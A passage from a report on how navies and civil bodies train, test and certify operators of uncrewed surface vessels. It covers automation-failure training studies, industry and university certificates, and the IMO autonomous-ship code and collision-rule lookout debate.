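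Carnegie Mellon University's *Training for Enlisted Robotics Operator / Maintainers* describes a six-week course for up to 18 people, followed by a week for a final challenge. Students begin with simple circuits and work through eight robots. *Robotics Training and Competition as Novel Validation for the RxS Rating* (Higashi and Flot, 2024) lists units on motors, sensors, waypoint navigation and collision avoidance, plus about half an hour a day of operating and repairing a robot. None of these units covers the COLREGs or keeping a lookout, so graduates would still need to learn both before supervising a USV in traffic.

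Two groups of 13 took the experimental version. The first, in summer 2024, had five sailors and eight civilians, and the second finished in March 2025.

### Quizzes, a general test and unfamiliar robots

*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports how the team measured learning about AI, using a short quiz before and after each AI unit and a general test of AI literacy before and after the training. In the second group, quiz scores rose clearly (p = 0.0002), but the questions were the same both times, so students may have remembered some of them. Scores on the general test did not improve significantly (p = 0.28), and answers about handling data got worse. The course gave students practice with data but did not emphasise the test's terminology.

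Multiple-choice questions about naval situations looked more useful. One described software that predicted landing-gear failures and engineers' reports too vague to check its predictions against, then asked how the reports would affect the software. Among the ten participants with a full set of scores, results on these questions correlated at 0.61 with how well they trained a robot's vision software, compared with 0.43 for the general test. The correlations with how well they explained their decisions in writing were 0.70 and 0.24. The general test better predicted how well they collected and labelled images, at 0.51 against 0.39. With ten people, differences of this size could easily be chance, but it is reasonable to expect questions about decisions on watch to predict performance there better than questions about definitions.

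The final competition tested performance on unfamiliar robots. Carnegie Mellon University's *Robotics Training and Competition as Novel Validation for the RxS Rating* set out a plan to use a new robot each year that none of the competing training programmes had included. In 2024 Higashi and Flot chose an amphibious robot, an uncrewed aircraft and a ground vehicle. In one event, the second group had a few hours to learn a new ground vehicle, drive it through a tented grid and identify objects in the data it collected.

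According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Prepares Navy Robotics Specialists for the Age of AI*, the trained sailors "significantly outperformed" a comparison group, but the announcement gives no scores. The comparison group was five early-career intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance specialists who joined only for the competition. The trained sailors may have won because they had learned general principles, or simply because they had just spent six weeks working with robots. A stronger experiment would train another group for six weeks on a single robot, then test both groups on the same unfamiliar robot.

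The university was also judging its own course. Higashi and Flot had planned to have outsiders design the competition to avoid bias, but the first ones dropped out. They had no established test to use instead. Carnegie Mellon University's *Robotics Training and Competition Validation* acknowledges that measures of performance on the rating's tasks "do not exist yet", and the team was developing the competition to provide them.

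### General principles or one system

Ross Higashi, who led the project, argues that robots change too quickly for training on a single platform to make sense. Sensing, perception and control have much in common across robots, so people who understand them should learn the next machine faster. The Navy's mixture of USVs supports this argument. A sailor who moves from a Corsair to a GARC still knows that radar and cameras can give conflicting readings, that a communications link can delay the picture and that another station may have control of the vessel.

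But operators also have to learn the specifics of each vessel, and practise until they can act on them without looking them up. A sailor who knows that another station may have control still has to know which button gets it back. The McCain's helmsman had about three minutes to carry out one particular procedure on one console. A towboat captain could not have known from general knowledge of autonomy that the GARC's software was designed to stay 80 metres away from everything.

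Drilling on one system can also leave operators unprepared for emergencies that appear in unfamiliar ways. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes tests in which Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams gave eighteen active 747 pilots emergencies in a Boeing 747 simulator. All eighteen responded correctly when the emergencies matched the ones in their training. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

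The pilots knew the procedures and the aircraft, so they probably struggled to recognise which emergency they faced. Geven said people have to learn this skill. A USV operator who always practises link loss with a red warning and a frozen picture may likewise fail to recognise it when the picture keeps moving but arrives ten seconds late. Drills on one vessel therefore need to vary the signs, the timing and the traffic, even though the correct procedure stays the same.

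A navy can combine the two approaches by teaching general principles once, then giving a shorter course and a test for each vessel. The U.S. Naval Academy's *USNA Integrates Robotics Autonomous Systems for Summer Training* (2026) describes an introduction to several systems alongside training in seamanship and navigation. Company staff gave midshipmen hands-on instruction on Havoc AI's Rampage, the GARC and a small data-collecting drone from Jaia Robotics. A day of field training like this can show people how much the systems differ, but it is too short for repeated practice. Manufacturers may also be less willing than independent instructors to show how their boats fail.

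### Practising with failures

Operators of software that rarely fails get little practice in noticing its failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether training could provide that practice. They recruited 24 engineering students in Berlin to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system, and later excluded one of them. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair.

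The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail. During practice, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent failed to notice the missed fault before the system reached an extreme state, compared with two of the eleven (18 percent) who had encountered missed faults in practice. The second group had also been checking the system more often, at about 19 readings a minute compared with 14.

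When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the two groups did about equally well, with 22 and 18 percent failing to notice. The first group had apparently learned from a single failure during the test what the second had learned during practice. For a USV operator, that first failure might cause a collision, so it is much better to experience it in a simulator.

The benefit did not extend to a different kind of failure. For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. About a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading needed to prove the aid wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which students who had met wrong diagnoses during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check the system more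 often when the aid was silent.

On an uncrewed surface vessel, the equivalent of a missed fault is a boat that never appears on the display, and the equivalent of a wrong diagnosis is a boat that the software misidentifies. An operator who has practised only with missing boats may still believe a wrong label. A course should therefore include both errors, along with delayed video and a screen that shows the wrong control mode.

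*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, is more pessimistic about training, concluding that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the errors people make when they rely on an imperfect aid. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners. The Berlin results fit this conclusion if training reduces overreliance without removing it. Some of the trained students still missed faults, and they had used the aid for only a few hours. Months of quiet watches might well weaken the effect of the training.

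Trainees should also experience automation failures while they are busy. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, a study in which people classified vessels, suggests that operators under high workload may stop tracking how well an aid performs and rely on their earlier judgement. Instructors could make the failures more realistic by having the automated advice be wrong more often in difficult encounters, since real software plausibly fails this way. *Transparent systems, opaque results* did this in a simulated task of avoiding other ships. Neither study compared training courses, so neither shows that a course designed this way would work.

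No course can include every failure, but people can practise their response to surprise. In an experiment published by EASA, the European aviation regulator, airline pilots trained in a classroom and a simulator to use a technique for managing startle. When they applied it after an unexpected event, they were better at collecting information. The technique would help a USV operator facing an unfamiliar fault, but not one who hasn't noticed that anything is wrong.

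### How quickly the skill fades

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. People who stopped using a skill lost half their accuracy gains after about 6.5 months and half their speed gains after about 13 months. An operator who has not practised for a year may therefore take control promptly but handle the boat badly.

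These averages cover many tasks, but a takeover depends heavily on working out what is happening. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research showing that people lose cognitive and accuracy-based skills faster than physical ones. Six months between practice takeovers is therefore probably too long.

Working regularly with automation may not preserve the skill either. The same paper describes a decline in doctors' detection rates in colonoscopies done without AI after AI-assisted detection came into use. The doctors were still performing the procedure, much as a USV operator may stand watch every week without ever steering. Something else that changed over the same period may explain the decline, so this evidence is only suggestive.

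Regulators in aviation and nuclear power encourage or require recent practice. A USV squadron could schedule an unannounced takeover in a simulator every three months, score both how quickly the operator took control and how well they handled the boat, and then adjust the interval based on the results. Carnegie Mellon was analysing how much its second group had retained.

### From the simulator to the sea

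A simulator lets an instructor repeat a dangerous failure without endangering anyone. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* recommends training operators on realistic simulators, including ones connected to real control hardware. It also finds that operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, so simulator time would be most useful for practicing these.

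The maritime simulator experiments described earlier, including the Norwegian ferry trials and MARIN's comparison of two teams, assessed operators more than they trained them. None compared people who had taken a course with people who had not, so they help identify what a course should cover but not how to teach it. The 12-person study in Arholm's review came closer to testing training, but it was very small.

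None of the training experiments tested its gains at sea. The Berlin students and the 747 pilots worked in simulators, and Carnegie Mellon's competition included a tented course and a lakeshore. A squadron could run such a test by giving half of a class practice with failures and the other half the same number of hours of practice without them. Both halves would then supervise a real USV in closed water, with a safety boat nearby. An assessor who did not know which training each person had received would introduce a fault and score the response.

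### An assessment with three boats

The following simulator scenario is an illustration and does not come from any navy's exam. An examiner would need to replace its distances and times with figures for the actual boats.

The candidate supervises three USVs in daylight. Boat 1 is working alone two miles away. Boat 2 is heading north at 10 knots, and Boat 3 is following 400 metres behind at the same speed. Their software avoids traffic it detects, but not other boats in the group. The examiner has degraded Boat 2's radar so that it loses small vessels without raising an alarm, and has added a five-second delay to the link in each direction.

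A fishing boat appears on Boat 2's camera, 1,000 metres away on the port bow. It is towing a net east at 4 knots and its bearing is not changing, so the two boats will collide in about three minutes. Boat 2's software does not respond because the radar has not detected the fishing boat. At the same moment, Boat 1 reports a slightly warm engine.

Under the COLREGs, Boat 2 has to keep clear of the fishing boat, which is displaying two black cones, one above the other with their points together, to show that it is engaged in fishing. A candidate might expect the fishing boat to give way, as an ordinary powered vessel would if it had Boat 2 on its starboard side.

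| Stage | Notice | Say | Do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fishing boat appears | Boat 3's radar shows it but Boat 2's does not; the bearing is steady; the picture is five seconds old | Tell the watch supervisor about the collision risk and the unreliable radar | Leave Boat 1's minor alarm for later |
| Takeover | The cones mean Boat 2 must keep clear; Boat 3 is close behind | Announce control of Boats 2 and 3 | Stop Boat 3, then Boat 2 |
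| Waiting for a response | The screen will not show a change for ten seconds | Tell the fishing boat by VHF radio that both USVs are stopping | Wait, then confirm that both have stopped |
| The fishing boat passes | Its net extends well behind it | Tell the supervisor when the boat and net are clear | Keep both USVs stopped until then; check Boat 1 |
| Afterwards | Boat 2's radar is still unreliable | Include the fault and the delay in the handover | Watch Boat 2's camera continuously, or move it out of traffic |

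Stopping is safer than steering behind the fishing boat because of the net, and because a delayed picture makes a close pass hard to judge. Suppose the examiner requires Boat 2 to stop at least 500 metres from the fishing boat's path. Boat 2 starts about 930 metres from that path, travels at about 5 metres a second and needs 10 metres to stop, so it must start slowing within about 80 seconds. The link delays the picture by five seconds and the order by another five, which leaves the candidate about 70 seconds to notice the fishing boat, decide and act.

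The order of the stops matters too. If the candidate stopped only Boat 2, Boat 3 would run into it about 80 seconds later. Stopping Boat 3 first widens the gap between them.

Any of these would fail the candidate:

- letting Boat 2 cross the 500-metre limit, even if it missed the fishing boat
- stopping Boat 2 and leaving Boat 3 heading towards it
- waiting for the fishing boat to give way
- investigating the radar or Boat 1's engine before stopping the two boats
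- sending conflicting orders during the ten-second wait
- returning Boat 2 to normal supervision as if its radar worked

The examiner should also vary the scenario so that candidates cannot pass by memorising it. In a second version, Boat 2's radar works, but the software labels the fishing boat as an ordinary powered vessel and keeps Boat 2 on course. The candidate has to reject the wrong label, a skill that the Berlin students did not gain from practising with missed faults. In a third version, the software identifies the fishing boat correctly and stops Boats 2 and 3 in good time. The candidate passes by checking this and leaving the controls alone.

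## Industry and university certificates for uncrewed vessel operators

The US Navy is short of people ashore to teach and test its new operators. A trade association, a university in Mississippi and a training company in Britain all offer certificates that might help. A commander would still have to qualify each sailor for a particular vessel before that sailor could stand watch, but an outside certificate could give squadrons a common starting point. It could also cover the company staff and hired crews who work on the same boats as sailors but do not come under the Navy's qualifications.

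### The Trusted UMS Operator Program

The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), which represents the drone and robotics industry, launched its Trusted UMS Operator Program in May 2025. "UMS" stands for uncrewed maritime systems, which include boats and underwater vehicles. Smith (2025) reports in *AUVSI Introduces Program to Standardize Training, Certification of UMS Operators* that AUVSI wanted common standards early because the drone industry had run into avoidable problems without them.

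AUVSI sets the standard and other organisations teach it. At the launch it named six: BlackSea, Saronic and Ocean Power Technologies, which all build USVs, and Chance Maritime Technologies, Safe Harbor Maritime and Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. Not all of them were ready to issue certificates. BlackSea became the first accredited provider that October, according to UAS Magazine's *AUVSI Accredits BlackSea as First Training Provider for Trusted UMS Operator Certification* (2025). Ocean Power Technologies (2025) announced its own approval in November, and AUVSI later accredited Saronic and Safe Harbor Maritime. Toboyko's *Embry-Riddle Dives Deeper Into Uncrewed Maritime Tech* reported that the university was still preparing to become a maritime provider around the turn of 2026.

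The months between selection and accreditation suggest that AUVSI checked something before approving a provider, but its announcements describe the criteria only in general terms. Ocean News & Technology's *AUVSI Welcomes Ocean Power Technologies as a Trusted UMS Operator Training Provider* refers to "established best practices in safety, operational competency, and ethical conduct".

The launch coverage and the providers' press releases leave out much of what a commander would need to know: how many levels the certificate has, what candidates must do on the water, what score fails them, how often they retake the test, and who audits the providers. They also leave out the number of operators certified. The programme's rules may well cover all of this, so a squadron should get them from AUVSI before giving the certificate any weight.

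AUVSI modelled the programme on an older one for drone pilots, which has three levels. Civil + Structural Engineer's *AUVSI launches Trusted Operator Program* describes the older certificate as a seal of approval for individual pilots and training organisations. AUVSI wrote a detailed manual for it, the *Trusted Operator Program Protocol Certification Manual* (2019). Vision Systems Design's *Unmanned systems* (2018) reports that the scheme's certifying bodies were separate from its training providers. The maritime rules may differ, but a buyer could reasonably ask for the equivalent manual and ask whether the same separation applies.

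### What NOAA and the Navy contributed

NOAA and the Navy helped AUVSI develop the maritime standard. The Navy's help came mainly from the Naval Oceanographic Office, which surveys the seabed and collects ocean data. Smith reports that the office also examined how to align its internal training so it could certify its own people under the programme. Jason McKenna, chief technology officer of the Navy's oceanography command, said that certifying sailors, marines and civilian operators could help keep their training up to date.

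McKenna endorsed the certificate but did not require it. Neither the launch coverage nor the providers' announcements mention a military command that requires the certificate or accepts it in place of its own qualification. The oceanographers' support is also weak evidence of what a GARC squadron needs, since running a survey is very different from escorting a warship through traffic.

NOAA signed its own training rules two months before the launch. It expects operators to have experience with their specific vessel and the conditions they will meet. Operators begin with basic operation in calm, controlled conditions while an expert watches, then take on harder tasks and more responsible roles. USV operators should also learn the COLREGs, collision avoidance and general maritime practice.

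The rules allow outside trainers with an established record, so an AUVSI course could count towards this preparation, but it could not replace experience on the specific vessel.

When NOAA's staff are new to a vessel, they most often turn to its manufacturer for expert advice. Once they have enough experience, they may lead the teaching themselves, alone or with the manufacturer. This is a sensible way to use the manufacturer's knowledge without depending on it permanently.

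### Builders as teachers and examiners

When a boat is new, the builder's staff may be the only people who have seen it fail. They know what the latest software update changed, and they can disable a sensor for an exercise and repair it afterwards. BlackSea was already training the Navy on the GARC when it joined the AUVSI programme, according to Intelligence Community News' *BlackSea selected for AUVSI's Trusted UMS Operator program*. A builder also has a reason to train operators well, because an accident could damage its reputation even if the operator was at fault.

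A vessel's builder may know only part of the system. BlackSea builds the GARC, but other companies supply autonomy software for it. A BlackSea instructor could therefore know the engine controls thoroughly and still have to ask one of those companies how the boat will behave when a towboat is alongside.

The objection to using builders is much stronger when they decide who passes. Saronic's accreditation authorises it to deliver "training, evaluation, and certification", according to Know Before You Fly's *Trusted Resource*. Saronic Technologies' job advertisement *Mission Operations Specialist, Training* (2026) combines writing courses, teaching them and assessing performance in one post. The trainees include customers and Defense Department partners. The advertisement does not mention the AUVSI certificate.

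Failing a customer's operators is awkward for a company that hopes to sell that customer more boats, and a high failure rate suggests that the teaching is poor or the boat is hard to use. The company also earns money from the course. Ocean Power Technologies told investors that its training would be "revenue generating" and would support its efforts to build recurring revenue. *Ocean Power Technologies Earns Trusted Operator Status*, in Ocean News & Technology, reported that the company holds AUVSI recognition as an operator, so it builds boats, operates them and trains others to operate them.

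The pressure to keep customers can influence even an honest examiner. Most of the harm would probably come from borderline candidates. Failing one upsets a customer immediately, but accidents from passing them happen only occasionally, perhaps years later, and investigators may then blame the operator.

Builders also have an interest in whether examiners attribute mistakes to the operators or to the equipment. Suppose a third of a class cannot tell which console controls the boat. An independent examiner might conclude that the display is confusing, as the NTSB did after the McCain collision. The builder could instead add an hour to the course and pass everyone at the second attempt, and the Navy would not learn that it had bought a confusing display.

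BlackSea also helped to shape the standard it now teaches, through Jim Kockler, who built and leads its training programme and sat on the AUVSI programme's founding committee. AUVSI's Casie Ocana, quoted in Intelligence Community News, presents the involvement of working operators and trainers as a strength, and few other people would have known enough to write a useful standard. Still, a committee of training providers could easily write one that fits the courses they already run. According to AUVSI's launch release, summarised in Ground News' *AUVSI Launches Trusted UMS Operator Program to Standardize Uncrewed* (2025), the programme aims to "eliminate barriers to growth", and a difficult exam can be such a barrier. NOAA and the Navy may have provided some balance, since they operate these vessels and do not sell them.

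The simplest safeguard is for the builder to teach and someone else to examine. A Navy assessor could test candidates on a fault the instructors have not seen and decide alone who passes. The builder's engineer could still explain what the boat did but would have no say in the result. AUVSI could similarly bar builders from certifying their own customers, or send an observer to some of the builders' exams.

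If independent examiners are scarce, the Navy could retest a random sample. Suppose a builder passes 20 sailors, four of whom are not ready. Retesting five of the 20 has about a 72 percent chance of including at least one of those four, and retesting ten raises it to about 96 percent. This assumes the second test reliably identifies anyone who is not ready. Even the smaller sample would give the builder a reason to be careful, as long as the builder does not know in advance who will be retested.

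### The Mississippi certificate

The University of Southern Mississippi and the Navy's oceanographers had earlier tried a different arrangement, in which the university taught the course. The first class began on 2 May 2017, according to *Navy Unmanned Certification Begins* (Turfitt, 2017). BlackSea therefore overlooked at least one earlier attempt when it announced in 2025 that no standard had previously existed for training and credentialing operators.

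The 15 students were military and civilian staff from the Naval Oceanographic Office, other oceanography units, a submarine development squadron, the Naval Undersea Warfare Center and NOAA. They studied nautical science, positioning in three dimensions, ocean policy and autonomous systems. The certificate had three tiers, which Turfitt calls novice, journeyman and expert.

Turfitt describes a three-month training cycle, but the classes seem to have lasted about a month, because the course's final week was to coincide with a demonstration of uncrewed systems in the Gulf of Mexico at the end of May. The demonstration gave students a useful chance to see the equipment working at sea, but that is not the same as a scored test in which each student operates a vessel.

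Rear Admiral Tim Gallaudet, who led the Navy's oceanographers, compared the programme to Project Mercury, the first American programme to put people in space. According to the U.S. Navy, he told the students that they would be very impressed with its progress in a year. The programme developed more slowly than he predicted. By about 2019, Tier 1 had become a five-week undergraduate course at the port of Gulfport, open to staff from the Navy, NOAA and the Coast Guard. The course covered marine instruments and autonomous vehicles, with practical work on both. *Development of Unmanned Maritime Systems (UMS) Pilot Training* (Delgado, Howden and Martin) lists the price for out-of-state students as about $8,000 in tuition and $840 in laboratory and field fees.

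The university had renamed the upper tiers "pilot" and "master/manager", but several courses in those tiers still had no catalogue numbers. Tier 2 was meant to teach students to match a vehicle to a task, plan its communications and safety, launch and monitor it, and fix common faults. Delgado and colleagues also wanted a simulator in which trainees could replay past missions and test how equipment problems would affect those missions.

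The first Tier 2 class finished in November 2021, more than four years after Gallaudet's speech. Our Mississippi Home's *USM's Uncrewed Maritime Systems Tier 2 Operator Certificate Program Graduates First Class* reports that all five graduates came from the Naval Oceanographic Office. Their five-week course focused on underwater gliders, which move by changing their buoyancy. The students learned to plan missions and to launch, pilot and recover a glider, and they piloted one in real conditions.

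Piloting a glider is very different from operating a USV. NOAA lists glider speeds of half a knot to two knots and puts gliders in their own category because their risks differ from those of other vehicles. Collisions are among the main risks of a USV, but someone could earn the Tier 2 certificate by piloting a glider expertly without ever having to judge whether a ship on a crossing course would hit it. The certificate suits pilots of the oceanographic office's gliders but is weak evidence that someone is fit to supervise a GARC.

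The university has since worked with industry on training for autonomous vessels. MarineLink's *Maritime Autonomy Operational Seminar Launched* describes an operator seminar with Sea Machines Robotics, which sells autonomous control systems. The university can offer independence, but it still needs manufacturers' help to teach their systems.

### The MASS Certified Professional scheme

The British training company SeaBot created a certificate called MASS Certified Professional (MASS is the civil term for autonomous ships). According to Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Fugro Receives First Professional Certificate To Operate Uncrewed Surface Vessels*, the first people to complete it worked in the Middle East office of Fugro, a survey company. They trained at SeaBot's academy in Southampton in subjects including mission analysis, situation awareness, cybersecurity and resource management.

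SeaBot Maritime's *MASS Certified Professional Training Scheme* describes instructor-led training, followed by a digital training record and an operator's logbook. The course combines general principles with the procedures of the student's own organisation, and teaches operators to treat the automated system as part of the team. SeaBot also trains people to handle a vessel remotely and has a simulated operations centre.

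The logbook may be the scheme's most useful feature for a navy, because operators can carry it from one employer or vessel to the next. It would have to record takeovers and lost links separately from hours on watch to help a commander judge whether an operator's skills are current. An assessor should also sign each takeover entry, since an operator may remember a clumsy takeover as a success.

SeaBot's description of the scheme does not mention use by the Royal Navy. Its link to civil regulation is clearer. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency, which regulates ship safety in the UK, approves courses for remote operators. Candidates who complete one qualify for an official certificate of proficiency, according to the agency's *RO Training Descriptor*. Infomarine reported in 2026 that SeaBot's separate Remote Operator Course in Plymouth had gained recognition under the agency's guidance.

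A regulator that sets the standard and approves the course gives some protection against a lenient provider, but training companies and universities, like builders, still have an incentive to pass paying students. International negotiators have since added a code for autonomous ships that deals with the competence of remote operators.

### Comparing the certificates

The published descriptions cover what students practise in much more detail than what they must do to pass. They also give no expiry dates, although operators' skills fade without practice. Until a scheme publishes a renewal rule, a squadron should treat that scheme's certificate as proof only that the holder completed a course on a certain date, and should test the holder again on the vessel and software they will use.

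| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Practical work on the water | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted UMS Operator | AUVSI, with help from NOAA, the Navy and industry | Accredited providers, including USV builders | Training on a provider's vessel, such as Ocean Power Technologies' WAM-V; no test described in the announcements | No period in the announcements |
| Mississippi Tier 1 | The university, with Navy oceanographers | The university | Field work with instruments and vehicles; the first class ended with a demonstration in the Gulf | No period in the course descriptions |
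| Mississippi Tier 2 | The university | The university | Launching, piloting and recovering an underwater glider | No period in the course descriptions |
| MASS Certified Professional | SeaBot | SeaBot | Remote handling of a vessel, then logged experience at work | No period in SeaBot's description |
| NOAA's internal training, for comparison | NOAA | NOAA's experts or the manufacturer's | Increasingly difficult operations on the specific vessel | No fixed period; experience must suit each operation |

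## International rules on the competence of civil remote operators

Employers decide for themselves how much a certificate from AUVSI or SeaBot is worth, whereas governments issue merchant officers' certificates under a treaty and recognise one another's. No treaty yet covers certificates for remote operators, but in May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships, which describes in general terms what a remote operator should be able to do. The code is voluntary and took effect on 1 July, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026).

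The code excludes naval vessels. Navies can still borrow from it, and civilians who work on naval USVs may one day hold certificates based on it.

### The code for autonomous ships

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* covers cargo ships that fall under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, and the shore centres that control them. IMO also invites governments to apply the code "as far as practicable" to ships under 500 gross tonnage, which include boats the size of a GARC. The code excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service, so it would not have covered NOAA's research boat on Lake Erie.

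Every ship under the code should have a human master, no matter how much of the steering is automated. The master may work ashore, but has to be on board if anyone else is. Several masters can take turns during a voyage as long as only one is responsible at a time. Each needs enough time to understand the situation before accepting command.

Remote operators should meet at least the qualification standards of the existing treaty on seafarers' training. They also need extra training in remote operations and an evaluation of their knowledge and proficiency. When they join a ship, they should learn the equipment and emergency procedures of both the ship and its control centre.

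Under the code, operators should be "always able and prepared" to take over from the software without putting the task at risk. The Norwegian ferry experiment suggests that no amount of training could guarantee this at 20 seconds' notice. The code partly allows for this by stating that operators should get "ample time and sufficient information", which puts some of the burden on designers, but it doesn't specify how much time is ample. It also doesn't limit the number of ships per operator. If a company adds a second ship to a centre approved to control one, the government may need to review the approval.

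The provisions on transferring control read almost like a response to the John S. McCain collision. Two stations should not be able to control a ship at once, the ship should never be without control during a transfer, and both the centre and the ship should clearly show who has control. The McCain's consoles did show this, but in small green text that nobody noticed. An inspector who only checks that an indicator exists could therefore approve a display as poor as the McCain's. A better check would be to ask several operators under pressure who has control.

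IMO plans to make the code mandatory. In December 2026 its Maritime Safety Committee is due to design an "experience-building phase", in which countries will report how the voluntary version works. Drafting of the mandatory version should follow in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group ran out of time in May to draft a framework for the experience-building phase, so a delay would not be surprising. Even on the official timetable, a sailor who joins the US Navy's robotics rating today could finish a four-year tour at sea before the code becomes mandatory.

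### A training treaty written for people on board

The existing treaty is the 1978 International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW). Article III applies it to seafarers "serving on board" seagoing ships. The convention's watchkeeping rules require the officer in charge of a navigational watch to be physically present on the bridge or in a directly associated location, such as the chartroom, which an operator working from a distant office cannot be.

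IMO's *Report of the MASS Working Group* (2021) acknowledged that its review of existing treaties had not analysed STCW's chapter on watchkeeping, and called this a potential gap. The group expected STCW to be among the later treaties to be adapted.

As a temporary measure, the new code lets a government treat a remote operations centre as a location directly associated with the bridge, so that the watchkeeping rules can apply to the people in it. One delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience of these centres to justify this. The objection is reasonable, because an officer in a chartroom can reach the bridge windows in a few steps and a remote operator cannot. Applying the watchkeeping rules to remote operators does not improve what they can see.

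The code is also loosely worded on qualifications. Under one paragraph, governments "may" consider STCW standards for roles in a remote centre, while under another, remote operators should meet at least the STCW level. Two countries could reasonably interpret these passages differently and end up with operators of quite different ability.

IMO plans to revise its rules for remote operators in three steps. It has finished the first, which was to put general provisions in the voluntary code. It will develop guidance on training and certification during the experience-building phase, and later write mandatory standards into "an appropriate IMO instrument", which could be an amended STCW or a different instrument.

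### Which rules bind a navy

STCW's Article III exempts people serving on warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. Each government must still ensure that these people meet the convention's requirements so far as is reasonable and practicable, without impairing the ships' operations, but it judges for itself what is practicable.

The COLREGs do not exempt warships. They apply to "all vessels upon the high seas" under Rule 1, and the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) notes that this includes warships and that the rules do not specifically preclude uncrewed vessels. Rule 1 mentions "ships of war" only to let governments give them additional lights, shapes and whistle signals. The drafters evidently considered warships and chose not to excuse them from keeping a lookout or giving way.

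| Rules | Civil autonomous cargo ship | Naval USV |
|---|---|---|
| COLREGs | Binding | Binding |
| STCW | Binding for crew on board; standards for remote operators still to come | Exempt, but the government should meet the requirements where reasonable and practicable |
| MASS Code | Voluntary; mandatory from 2032 at the earliest | Excluded |

A boat with nobody aboard may not count as a "warship", since the law of the sea defines a warship partly by its naval crew. This makes little difference to training, because the exemptions also cover other government vessels on non-commercial service.

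No treaty requires the operator of a naval USV to have passed any course or examination, whereas a merchant officer who encounters that USV must hold a certificate that required knowledge of the COLREGs. Each navy therefore decides who may supervise a USV, what they must learn, who examines them, how long the qualification lasts and how many vessels one person may watch. It has no comparable freedom over how the vessel behaves in traffic. After a collision, a court would probably still want to know what the operator had learned.

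### Whether a lookout can be ashore

All of this assumes that remote operators can keep a proper lookout, as Rule 5 requires. In February 2024, Brennan Suffern, a junior Coast Guard officer, argued that they cannot, both in the U.S. Naval Institute's journal *Proceedings* and in the institute's podcast episode *USVs Don't Comply with Collision Regulations* (2024).

Suffern accepts that the text of Rule 5 does not plainly require anyone to be on board, but he argues that mariners and courts have always understood a "proper" lookout to mean a trained person physically present on the vessel. He cites *Farwell's Rules of the Nautical Road*, a standard textbook, which treats cameras and microphones as supplements to a lookout rather than substitutes. He also cites court decisions, including an 1872 case in which the court called the lookout's duty one of the "highest importance" and a 1978 case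 in which failing to post a lookout was both negligent and a breach of a statutory duty.

The textbook supports him better than the cases do. The cases show that judges treat a missing lookout severely, but they involved crewed vessels that had kept a poor lookout or none. The courts did not have to decide whether the lookout must be on deck or can watch a screen.

Suffern also doubts that satellite links are reliable enough to maintain the lookout that Rule 5 requires "at all times", even if cameras and microphones can provide sight and hearing. This argument is harder to answer than his first. During the Starlink outage off California, nobody ashore could have kept a lookout through the boats' cameras over that network. Only detection software on the boats or people on nearby vessels could have done so.

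He also argues that most USVs are ordinary power-driven vessels and have to give way like any other. An ordinary delay on its link does not make a USV "not under command", because that status requires an exceptional circumstance such as a breakdown. Having a remote pilot does not make it "restricted in her ability to manoeuvre" either, because that status depends on the vessel's work, and remote piloting is just how the vessel navigates.

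Suffern warns that breaking the rule gives adversaries a pretext for seizing boats. China took an American drone in 2016 and Iran took a Navy USV in 2022, both citing the safety of navigation. Both countries returned the craft, though Navy specialists said cameras were missing from the one Iran took. These cases are weak evidence that better compliance would prevent seizures, because the drone China took was an underwater glider and a government that wants to inspect an American sensor can probably find another reason.

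The simplest reply to Suffern is that the rule describes a job without specifying who must do it or from where. A contributor to the gCaptain forum thread *Saildrones <-> Colregs* wrote that a proper lookout "is a concept, not a person", and that the right instruments and a proper connection could provide one. A forum post has no legal authority, but this one states the disagreement well. The US government also assumes that these craft can operate lawfully. According to Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, the 2022 edition of the Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations describes them as able to "exercise any internationally lawful use of the seas". That supports their right to be at sea but doesn't explain how they keep a lookout.

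IMO's new code, which came two years after Suffern wrote, is a stronger reply. It allows remote operators to keep a safe watch "without being physically present on board" and requires the ship to comply with the COLREGs. These provisions are consistent only if a remote watch can satisfy Rule 5 in at least some circumstances. The code is voluntary and does not amend the COLREGs, so a court could still disagree. But Suffern's case rests on how the maritime community understands a proper lookout, and IMO's member governments are a large part of that community. The NTSB's findings on Lake Erie support the same conclusion.

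Rule 5 still applies to every vessel, but *Seabots are coming here* describes a proposal by a US advisory council on navigation safety to add "manned" to it, so that only manned vessels would need a lookout. The council also proposed giving autonomous craft priority over most crewed ones. Under those rules, the pleasure boat on Lake Erie would have had to keep clear of a nearly invisible research boat that was not required to look out for it. Suffern makes a more sensible proposal for new international rules that might require every USV to carry an all-round infrared camera and a microphone able to pick up other ships' sound signals. A navy could fit both without waiting for a treaty.

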